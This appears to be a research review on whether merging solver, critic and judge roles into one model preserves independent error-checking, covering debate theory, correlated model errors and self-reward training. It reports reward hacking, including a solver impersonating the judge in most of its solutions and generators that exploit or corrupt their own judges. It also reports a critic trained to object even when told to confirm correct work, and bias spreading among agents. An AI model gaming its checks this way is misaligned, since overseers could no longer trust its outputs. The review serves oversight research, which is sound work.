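Some high error correlations are weaker evidence of dependence between models than they seem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so all the models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters make independent guesses that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happen. The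 outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86, even though the guesses are independent.

### Why a different family barely changed false agreement

Gorbett and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view. They tested whether choosing a checker from another model family reduces false agreement. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, and five sets of true and false claims.

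These results concern verdicts read from the models' internal activations by two types of probe. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe finds the boundary between true and false claims by logistic regression. Averaged over all pairs, Gorbett and colleagues found:

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
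|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families with both probes, but false agreement fell with one and rose with the other. This can happen because correlation affects only the second term of the formula for false agreement. If both models accept 21% of false claims, the first term, agreement by chance, is 4.4%. A correlation of 0.36 adds 6.0 points, for a total of 10.4%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower the total to 8.7%. But if the less correlated models each accept 24% of false claims, the total is 10.5%.

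Two of the five families in the experiment had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, same-family and cross-family pairs had almost equal average error rates. With mass-mean probes, false agreement was then 9.8% in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With logistic probes, it was 8.4% in both. Among pairs of similarly sized models, even the reduction in correlation from crossing families was no longer statistically clear.

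False agreement varied far more across individual pairs than across these averages, from 0.5% to 29%. So a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

In the same experiment, the second model exposed an average of 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the probe. If the models' errors had been independent, with error rates unchanged, it would have exposed roughly 80%. Separate models therefore provided about half the protection that independence would give. This supports the claim that they share most of their errors, but no longer catching the other 40% would still be a large loss.

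### Agents become more alike when they interact

In many protocols, the agents also read one another's work, which can remove some of the differences they started with. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that reviewed code, job applications and scientific papers over five rounds. The agents had different roles, such as checking code for security or readability, but in most groups they all ran on the same open model. In most settings, the variance of the agents' scores fell to about half its initial value or less.

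Agreement among code reviewers can be a good sign, because another agent rewrites the code after each round and may have fixed the faults they found. The overall rate of security flaws in the resulting code fell by up to half. But in code that the reviewers rated fit for use, some types of flaw became more common over the rounds, including one that lets an attacker send users to a malicious website. Several of these flaws recurred across models, and groups made up of different models still overlooked them.

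The scores for the job applications also converged, even though the applications didn't change between rounds. In one test, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one agent to favour some ethnic groups for two rounds and then removed the instruction, but the other agents had picked up the bias and kept it. An early mistake can also influence everything that follows in a single context.

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, compared teams of one model with teams of three: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The teams worked on optimisation problems, which a program scored automatically. Before the agents read one another's solutions, the average distance between those solutions was 0.315. Afterwards it was 0.229. The researchers also measured how much each way of working together improved the result over separate attempts, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible score:

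| Way of working | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Agents revise a solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Separate proposals, then one synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Reading one another's solutions helped single-model teams slightly and made mixed teams worse. Ann and colleagues call this loss the interaction tax. Part of the difference arises because mixed teams had a better starting point, since the best of three different proposals is often good. Each setup was also run only five times, and excluding one problem shrank the advantage of mixed teams over single-model teams from 0.188 to 0.014.

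Criticism between different models worked when the fault was easy to locate. On a packing problem, a critic could see that the chosen items weighed too much and suggest dropping one. Mixed teams found a valid solution in all ten debates, compared with two of ten for single-model teams. Another problem required a set of numbers with no three evenly spaced, and evenly spaced triples are hard to spot. Mixed teams failed in all ten debates on this problem, while single-model teams succeeded in six.

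Debate can also turn a common mistake into a unanimous one. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu studied groups of small open models that answered multiple-choice questions, saw their peers' votes, and could then change their answers. Groups that started mostly right almost always ended with the right answer. Groups that started mostly wrong reached the right answer in at most 32% of cases on a set of questions based on popular misconceptions, and at most 36% on a set of science questions.

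Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups of different models answered 60% to 66% of the misconception questions correctly, while their best member alone answered 71% to 77%. However, the agents saw only votes, not arguments, so a correct minority could not explain why the others were wrong. In a real debate, the minority might sometimes persuade them with a good argument.

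Hu also shows why it is hard to keep the useful changes and block the harmful ones. Changing an answer does harm only if the first answer was right, so an agent must know whether it was right to recognise a harmful change, which is the problem of self-verification again. When Hu compared a right and a wrong answer from the same model, the best available signal, such as the model's confidence, ranked the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

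Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, found that mixing different models gave only modest and inconsistent gains in accuracy. Accuracy improved much more when the more reliable agents had more influence, and fell when the less reliable ones did. Agents also gave the same evidence more weight when it came from a high-status source, particularly when it was weak or wrong.

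These results strengthen the case that distillation loses little independence when the original protocol is a loose debate, because after the first round each agent has the others' reasoning in its context, as a distilled model does. The results matter less for a protocol in which the checker gives its verdict before reading the other agents' verdicts.

### Why a separate checker can still help

The main reply is that a checker from another family does seem to help when it judges answers that a model has produced. Lu and colleagues found higher verifier gains across families. Gorbett and colleagues measured a small effect, but they counted joint mistakes as a share of all the false claims in a fixed set, whereas every wrong answer in the study by Lu and colleagues was an error the solver had made.

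The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims:

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | First model's errors that the second also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by only 1.6 percentage points across all false claims. But the first model's errors make up just a fifth of those claims, so the same change exposes another 8 in every 100 of its errors. An improvement that looks negligible on a fixed set of claims can therefore be useful to someone checking a particular solver.

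The last row, which describes a model that repeats its own verdict every time, is the most relevant to distillation. Gorbett and colleagues compared different models from the same family, usually of different sizes, whereas Lu and colleagues compared a model with itself. Replacing a checker from another family with one from the solver's own family may therefore weaken checking only slightly, while replacing it with the solver itself weakens it much more. Real self-checks should do better than the last row, because a second pass can still catch slips.

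A solver's answers also come with reasoning, and a checker that tends to reason in the same way may find a faulty step convincing. This fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Gorbett and colleagues used bare claims and turned off the models' reasoning, so their experiment couldn't show this effect.

Still, part of the higher gain across model families may come from weaker solvers, whose mistakes are often easier to find. A better test would have the same pairs of models check both a fixed set of claims and each other's answers, and compare their miss rates on errors of similar difficulty.

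The error rates in these experiments also affect how much a different checker helps. If two models each accept 21% of false claims, lowering their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of false claims both accept by about 16%. If they each accept only 5%, the same change reduces it by 24%, because less of the overlap comes from chance. Frontier models may therefore gain more from a different checker than these open models did, if their errors haven't become more correlated as their accuracy has improved.

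Distillation can remove only as much independence as the original protocol had. In the main experiments by Luo and colleagues, the debaters were copies of one model that read one another's work, so they had little independence to lose. A checker from another model family that sees only the finished answer is more independent. If it exposes 40 of every 100 errors, as the average second model did in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, a distilled model has to catch those 40 itself to be as safe as the original protocol.

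## Does a critic inside the same model still have a reason to object?

A critic may accept a wrong answer because it can't detect the error, in which case it needs different knowledge or outside evidence. It may also accept one because training never rewarded it for pointing out errors, in which case it needs a different reward. Here, a model has a reason to object if training makes it more likely to object to wrong answers.

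### Debate as a zero-sum game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. But because one debater's gain is the other's loss, a debater can win by exposing an error in the other's answer. The safest strategy is therefore to give an answer with no error to expose. Irving and colleagues hope that this holds at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy.

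Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could oversee strong debaters. Suppose the solver claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are only 6. It also has to state how many primes lie below 8. If it gives the right number, 4, it has committed itself to 3 primes from 8 to 15, but there are only 2. The critic identifies that half as false, and the solver has to split it again. After four splits, the dispute is about whether 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that one claim. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough.

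Irving and colleagues state this idea as a theorem. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If only one side presents evidence, the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

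The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computation this takes. In the prime example, the critic must know the right count for every half. The judge must also apply the rules correctly. Irving and colleagues worry that people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they leave open whether human judges are good enough. A further assumption is that training can find something close to optimal play.

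Their one experiment tested only part of this. An image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, while two players saw the whole image. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with the players' pixels. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the player arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to commit to one in advance. The players chose their moves by a search that could consult the classifier directly, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce such players.

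### An honest side with limited computing time

The original theorem may require the honest debater to take exponentially many steps, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and still wins against an opponent with unlimited time.

In their definition, one side argues that the answer to a question is yes and the other that it is no. Let *V* = 1 mean that the judge decides for yes. The protocol must satisfy

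P(*V* = 1) ≥ *c* if the true answer is yes,

P(*V* = 1) ≤ *s* if the true answer is no,

where *c* is above one half and *s* below it. The honest side follows a prescribed strategy, and each condition has to hold against every possible opponent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*.

Suppose working out the answer takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory. In the simplest version, which assumes human judgement is consistent, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps and the judge on the order of *S* log *T*. The number of questions a human must answer stays fixed as the task grows, so a person could help oversee the drafting of a long contract by reading a few sentences of it.

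These results still require the solver to be able to write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, given enough time. Both debaters must also predict well what a person would decide about each step.

Irving and colleagues would let a developer drop the debate after training, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running it. In their design, users trust the solver's answer unless the opponent points out a flaw. The opponent's silence is evidence for the answer only if the opponent would have objected to a flaw. An opponent that shares the solver's blind spot can't follow the honest strategy, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

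### One network with two rewards

Neither theorem requires the debaters to have different weights. Irving and colleagues planned to train debaters by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a network plays against itself.

Self-play works because each role has its own reward. The solver's reward, *r*, is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. Training credits each passage only with the reward of the role that wrote it. If training used the sum of the two rewards, the network would receive 1 whatever it wrote and would learn nothing. With separate rewards, critiques that lower *r* become more likely when the network has the critic's prompt, even though the same weights wrote the solution.

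Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried this with Llama3-8B, a small open model, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies debated questions about short stories, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the story passages the debaters quoted.

The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated itself, and training favoured speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. Its win rate against other versions from the training run was 31% after imitation alone and 67% after self-play, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher after self-play. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

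However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Averaged over the training run, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both sides, each written without seeing the other side's arguments. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates. Self-play mainly taught the model to present better evidence, and the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that opposed rewards teach a model to find faults.

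*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. The critic saw the finished solution but not the solver's private reasoning. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the rewards were set without the answer key.

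Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that learned from the answer key.

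The solver and critic shared all their weights, so shared weights alone do not remove the incentive to object. In preliminary tests, fixed critics from outside the training run did no better than no critic, which suggests that training the critic alongside the solver helped.

The reward also overrode instructions. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

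### What distillation does to the payoffs

Distillation usually removes the critic's separate reward. Take the wrong answer of 24 to the egg problem. Suppose the judge rejects it 80% of the time if the critic objects and 10% of the time if the critic accepts it. Suppose also that an objection leads the model to the right answer 30% of the time. The critic's average reward then depends on the training method:

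| Training method | Reward for objecting | Reward for accepting | Gain from objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Common reward if the judge accepts 24 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Common reward for a right final answer | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Imitation of transcripts | None | None | None |

If the critic and the role it checks share a reward for the judge's approval, the critic has a reason not to object, because an objection lowers the reward for both. A shared reward for right answers is better, but the critic then gains only if its objection leads to a correction. If the model can detect an error but can't fix it, the critic gains nothing by objecting, even though a warning would still be useful.

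Imitation training has no reward and only raises the probability of whatever the transcripts contain. If the recorded critics objected to one in five wrong totals of this kind, the student learns to object about one time in five, and nothing in the training pushes that rate higher. AgentArk's step rewards don't encourage objections either, because they favour steps that agree with the debaters' consensus.

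Opposed rewards can also encourage the critic to attack right answers. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a right answer 20% of the time if the critic objects and 5% of the time if the critic accepts. The critic's expected reward is then 0.20 for objecting and 0.05 for accepting. This fits the behaviour of the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained. The judge learns little from the fact that such a critic objects, so it has to assess the objection itself.

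A critic rewarded for correct verdicts can still gain very little from checking carefully. *PROVE* (2026) analyses agents that accept or reject one another's work. If a peer is right with probability *p*, accepting its work without evidence earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it without evidence earns 10(1 − *p*). Blind acceptance therefore earns more than blind rejection whenever the peer is right more than half the time.

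With a peer that is right 90% of the time, blind acceptance earns 9 points. A careful check that gives the right verdict 95% of the time would earn 9.5, only half a point more. A penalty for accepting wrong work can change this, but its weight would have to exceed about 11 in the environment that *PROVE* studies. The required weight grows without limit as the peer approaches perfect accuracy. Distillation that improves the solver therefore also weakens the incentive to check it, and a model trained on its own verdicts can end up accepting everything.

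Developers can still reward objections in a single training run that merges the roles, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded its proof generator for admitting that its own proof was worthless. Whether a distilled checker has a reason to object therefore depends on how developers reward it.

### Rewarding a critic for improvement

A critic can also gain by objecting when it and the model it checks are trained toward the same result. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two separate models, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to cooperate on safety. One answers users. The other labels each answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or satisfactory, and gives advice if it finds a problem. An answer scores 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise.

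The critic's main reward is the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original. Advice that turns an unsafe answer into a good one earns 1, and advice that changes nothing earns 0. If the reward were the final score alone, the critic would also earn 1 when the original answer was already good and the advice changed nothing.

The researchers tested the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and with harmless requests that sound risky. Averaged over several sets of prompts, the results were:

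| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model trained on the answer score | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two roles without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two trained models, critic rewarded for improvement | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Two trained models, critic rewarded for the final score | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Cooperation therefore worked well here. Rewarding improvement instead of the final score reduced successful attacks by more than half, though it came with slightly more needless refusals.

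The method also needs a standard from outside the two models. The critic earns the reward for improvement only if its label matches one from another language model acting as judge. Without this condition, the critic's advice was still useful but its labels became less accurate. In the first stage of training, the critic also earns a reward for the right label alone, so an accurate warning is rewarded even if the other model fails to act on it. Zhang and colleagues drop this reward in the second stage, when most answers are already satisfactory, to avoid training the critic on mostly one kind of label.

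The formula then doesn't penalize false alarms. If the critic flags a good answer, its label is wrong, so its reward for improvement is zero even if the advice ruins the answer. This may be one reason the critic came to intervene more often. On one set of harmless requests, it gave feedback on 43.1% of answers after the second stage, compared with 29.9% without that stage.

The two models had separate weights, so the experiment doesn't show that one network could learn both roles as well. But the reward doesn't require separate weights. A developer could score the critical passages in a single model's output by how much they improve the answer.

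### Three sources of collusion-like correlation

Roles in one network can fail to expose each other's errors even without coordinating. A shared reward, a shared bias or a preference for familiar text is enough to cause this, though more capable models might also coordinate deliberately.

The table of payoffs shows the effect of a shared reward. A developer can test for this effect by training the same critic with a separate reward and checking whether it objects to more of the wrong answers.

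A shared bias is harder to remove. Opposed rewards encourage the critic to search harder for errors, but they can't supply a fact the network lacks. The judge may have the same bias. If it also misreads "a third as many yellow eggs as pink", it will reject a correct objection, and training will make such objections rarer.

Kenton and colleagues found a related gap between what a critic can detect and what it can get a judge to accept. The critic became good at classifying solutions as right or wrong when they rewarded it using an answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy, to give the critic much of a training signal.

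A critic's advantage over the judge also matters without any training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prompted one model to both propose an answer and criticise it, while a weaker model judged. They tested five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding the critic made the judge clearly more accurate and cut its miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate had no measurable effect. The judges in those two pairs also checked the answers less often when they had a criticism to read.

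If one distilled model plays solver, critic and judge, it will probably resemble the two pairs that failed, because the critic is no more capable than the judge. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, though, and a critic could also gain an advantage from a tool or a source that the judge hasn't seen.

A model may also favour text that resembles its own. Elasky and colleagues list this "self-enhancement bias" among the known weaknesses of language models as judges. Goel and colleagues found that the judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves. This preference differs from a shared bias because the critic may be able to recognise the same error when it is worded differently.

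A developer could separate the effect of familiar wording from other causes of missed errors by having another model rewrite the solutions while leaving the errors in place. Suppose a critic accepts 60 of 100 wrong solutions in its own model's wording, but only 45 after they are rewritten. The wording would account for the difference of 15, and the critic would miss the other 45 because they are hard to spot or because it shares the solver's blind spots. Opposed rewards should weaken the preference for familiar text, since a critic that accepts it too readily loses debates, but Kenton and colleagues did not measure this.

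### When discussion makes the critic worse

Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared shared and separate weights directly in *Beyond Reward Scoring*. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that handles images and text, to judge which of two answers people preferred. The critic judged first, the solver judged after reading the critic's reasoning, and the critic judged again after reading the solver's. Human labels determined the rewards, with an extra penalty if the critic abandoned a correct first verdict.

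In one version, a single set of weights played both solver and critic under different prompts. Late in training, the critic's first judgements were right 65.96% of the time and its final ones 62.91%, while the solver's were right 63.65% of the time. These figures come from the training data, so they don't measure accuracy on new examples. The gap also varied over shorter periods.

The critic's final judgements were less accurate than its first ones even when the critic and solver had separate weights, so shared weights can't fully explain the drop. A more likely cause is that the critic had read the solver's reasoning, much as agents in a group become more alike when they read one another's work. The critic also didn't see its own first verdict when it judged again, which may have made the penalty for abandoning that verdict less effective.

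On new examples, sharing weights had only a small effect on judgement. The critic was right 74.80% of the time with shared weights and 76.92% with separate ones, and the solver's accuracy was almost the same. The quality of the solver's own answers differed more, with training improving them by an average of 0.42 points across eight measures with shared weights and 2.43 points with separate ones. Zou and colleagues take this as support for specialised models, though they tested only one model size.

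If reading the solver's reasoning causes the drop, a developer can keep the shared weights and record the critic's verdict before the discussion starts. This isn't possible when one run writes both parts, because the solver's reasoning is already in the context when the critic's part begins.

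## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts

A developer who has merged the solver and the critic can also use the model's own verdicts as its reward. Training then needs no answer key, human raters or second model. But it also pushes up the ratings the model gives its answers, and these can rise even if the answers don't get better.

Suppose a model answers 27 to the egg problem in 60% of its attempts and 24 in the rest. Acting as its own judge, it accepts every 27 and half of the 24s, so its average reward is 0.8. Several changes would raise the average to 1:

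| Change | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.8 |
| The model always answers 27 | 100% | 1 |
| The model argues for 24 in a way that always convinces the judge | 60% | 1 |
| The judge accepts every answer | 60% | 1 |

All three changes earn the same reward, but only always answering 27 makes the model more accurate.

If *P*(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* and *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for it, the average reward is the sum of *P*(*y*)*R*(*y*) over all answers. A small training update changes this average by about

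Σ Δ*P*(*y*) · *R*(*y*) + Σ *P*(*y*) · Δ*R*(*y*).

The left-hand sum comes from changes in what the model answers, and the right-hand sum comes from changes in how it judges. With a fixed judge, the right-hand sum is zero, and the reward can rise only if the answers change. Reinforcement learning usually treats each score as a constant and adjusts the weights only to change the answers. But if the same weights also produce the scores, those adjustments change the scores too.

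*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) calls the two resulting failures exploiting and rewriting. In exploiting, the model finds errors that the judge can't detect. In rewriting, the training update changes the judge itself, for example by making it more lenient.

### Always-yes collapse

In *Soft-SVeRL* (May 2026), researchers at Cohere trained a language model with 7 billion weights on its own verdicts. The model had to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the model judged its own answers against each item. An answer earned the full reward if it passed every item and partial credit otherwise.

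The researchers then tested the model on IFEval, 541 prompts whose requirements ordinary software can check. Without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps, while the reward the model gave itself rose. They call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge ends up answering yes to almost every item, whether or not the answer meets the requirement.

They give two causes. The judge starts with the same biases as the solver, so it is most overconfident about the kinds of answer the solver produces most easily. The two also share weights, so training can make the judge more lenient.

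Leniency alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell so much. Once a judge accepts everything, all attempts earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor bad answers over good ones. The model must have learned to give worse answers before that point, probably because the judge was already scoring some bad answers above good ones.

The researchers used three safeguards. They had the model judge each item several times, which makes the verdict less random. They also trained it as a judge, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers. Finally, they penalised yes votes on items in answers that had failed at least part of the checklist. The full training objective was

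*J* = *J*<sub>answers</sub> + *λ*<sub>v</sub> *J*<sub>judging</sub> − *λ*<sub>p</sub> *J*<sub>yes</sub>,

where *λ*<sub>v</sub> and *λ*<sub>p</sub> set the weight of the judge training and of the penalty. The results were:

| Source of the reward | Steps | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Own verdicts, labelled examples, penalty, three votes | 100 | 75.6% |
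| The same, plus the model's recent answers | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Fixed copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 200 | 84.0% |
| Software that checks the rules | 200 | 87.2% |

The model improved by about 3 points with all the safeguards, compared with 8 to 10 points when a stronger separate model was the judge. The sampling error of one score on 541 prompts is almost 2 points, so the differences between the safeguarded versions could be chance. The safeguarded runs show that self-reward can produce a small gain, but they lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would still prevent a collapse after 400 steps.

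The labelled examples are probably the most important safeguard for independence, because they are the only one with information from outside the model. The labels for the model's recent answers came from its own votes, and the researchers added an item as a correct example if at least 75% of the votes on it were yes. An error the model consistently overlooks would therefore enter the training data labelled as correct.

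The fixed copy of the initial model had the same blind spots as the solver at the start, but its weights didn't change, and accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that the shared updates caused most of the collapse. However, the two runs had different lengths, and the researchers did not set them up as a matched comparison.

### Frozen and shared judges compared

Chen and Pan made that comparison in October 2026, though with image generators instead of language models. Their main model, Scale-RAE, has about 3.9 billion weights. Its language component helps generate an image from a prompt and can also read the finished image in the model's internal format, before another component turns it into pixels. The language component also serves as the judge. It estimates whether the image matches the prompt, and the strength of its "yes" is the reward.

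In the shared condition, the judge used the model's weights as they changed during training, while in the frozen condition it used a copy of the original weights. The generator could change equally in both, so any difference between the conditions came from the judge. Nothing directly rewarded the judge for leniency, because training treated the score as a plain number in both conditions.

Chen and Pan measured image quality with two benchmarks that played no part in the training. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, and DPG-Bench uses longer and more detailed prompts. To test the judge itself, they prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one image that matched and one that didn't. The ranking score is the probability that the judge prefers the matching image, so guessing would give 0.5. The results after 2,000 steps were:

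| Judge | Change on GenEval | Change on DPG-Bench | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | −7.6 points | −3.0 points | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Shared | −9.4 points | −3.9 points | 0.812 | 0.630 |

The frozen judge couldn't change, so exploitation must have caused the whole 7.6-point fall. The shared judge also became worse at telling good images from bad ones, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. Simple leniency can't explain this loss, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. The judge did worst on images that nearly matched the prompt.

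Scores in this study typically varied by about a point between groups of runs, so the 1.8-point gap between the two conditions on GenEval is not firm evidence that rewriting reduced quality. The conditions differed clearly on another measure, in which Chen and Pan compared the rise in the model's own score with the change in the average score from three separate models trained on human preferences. The two scores moved further apart in all five shared runs than in any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times.

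Most of the errors were in what the images depicted. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead, and a white truck became a van, but the images still looked normal and remained varied. Three people compared images from before and after training for 100 prompts, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged the image from before training more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen condition and 74% of comparisons with the shared condition. They had no clear preference about visual quality.

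Sharing weights did not always cause this failure. In a control experiment, the reward was how well the model could restore its own image after adding noise, a task that requires no judgement about meaning. The images became less varied, but GenEval fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, whether or not the judge shared the generator's weights.

### Why a frozen judge goes stale

Freezing the judge prevents training from changing it, but its scores can then diverge from those of the three separate models as the generator changes. The rank correlation between them was 0.76 at the start of training. By the end, it was only 0.18 on the generator's current images, although the judge still scored 0.812 on the 300 original pairs.

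The images the judge had to score changed. Training produces fewer images that the judge can recognize as bad. The remaining images increasingly differ in ways the judge can't see or gets wrong, so its scores become less informative about quality. A developer who tested the judge only on a fixed set of old examples would not notice this decline.

Updating the judge as the solver changes may not fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a range of such methods, including some in which one model is both judge and solver. It warns that the judge and solver can settle into a new form of the same failure that is harder to detect.

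Chen and Pan found that updating the judge on its own labels soon stopped helping. They trained the generator in five rounds. After each round, the judge labelled the current images, was trained on those labels and was then frozen again. Its agreement with the separate models recovered to 0.50 after the first update but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within every round. The new labels exposed the judge to current images but added no new evidence about which ones were good.

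They also tried intermediate arrangements in which the judge followed the generator slowly or for a limited time. The last column shows the change in the separate models' average score, in standard deviations of the original images' scores:

| Judge's weights | Loss in ranking score | Change in separate models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the generator | 0.18 | −1.19 |
| Moving average of the generator's weights | 0.12 | −0.83 |
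| Shared for 250 steps, then frozen | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| Frozen from the start | 0 | −0.58 |

The more isolated the judge was, the better it kept its ability to rank images. But about half of the fall in the separate models' score remained even with a fully frozen judge. On GenEval, exploitation accounts for about four-fifths of the loss, so the relative size of the two failures depends on the measure.

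### What sparse external anchors repaired

Isolation can't correct errors that the judge already makes, so Chen and Pan added evidence from outside the model. They let the judge follow the generator for 250 steps and then froze it. After that, scores from the three separate models replaced the judge's for a small share of the images, serving as external anchors.

| Share of images with an external score | Frozen after 250 steps | Shared judge |
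|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

These figures again show the change in the separate models' score. One external score for every 16 images removed almost all of the decline when the judge was frozen. Even one for every four images was not enough with a shared judge, because the external scores had to make up for the damage to the judge as well as its original errors.

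The separate models supplied part of the reward in these runs, so their own scores are no longer an independent measure of success. The benchmarks are a fairer test:

| Source of the reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | 76.9 | – |
| Frozen judge alone | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.5 |
| Frozen judge, 1 in 16 images scored externally | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.6 |
| Full method, 1 in 16 images scored externally | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.9 |
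| Three preference models score every image | 51.5 | 77.8 | 7.4 |
| Separate vision-language model scores every image | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.4 |

The full method also has the frozen judge score noisy versions of each image, so that an image can't earn a high reward through a small detail that only works in the finished version. To choose images for external scoring, the method uses the generator's current weights as a second judge and picks the images whose scores from the current weights most exceed the frozen judge's. A growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests where training has distorted the verdicts.

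When the three preference models scored every image, their average score rose sharply, but the benchmarks improved less than when the models scored only one image in 16. The generator had apparently begun to exploit these models too. Using a mixture of judges with different weaknesses may therefore be safer than relying entirely on one.

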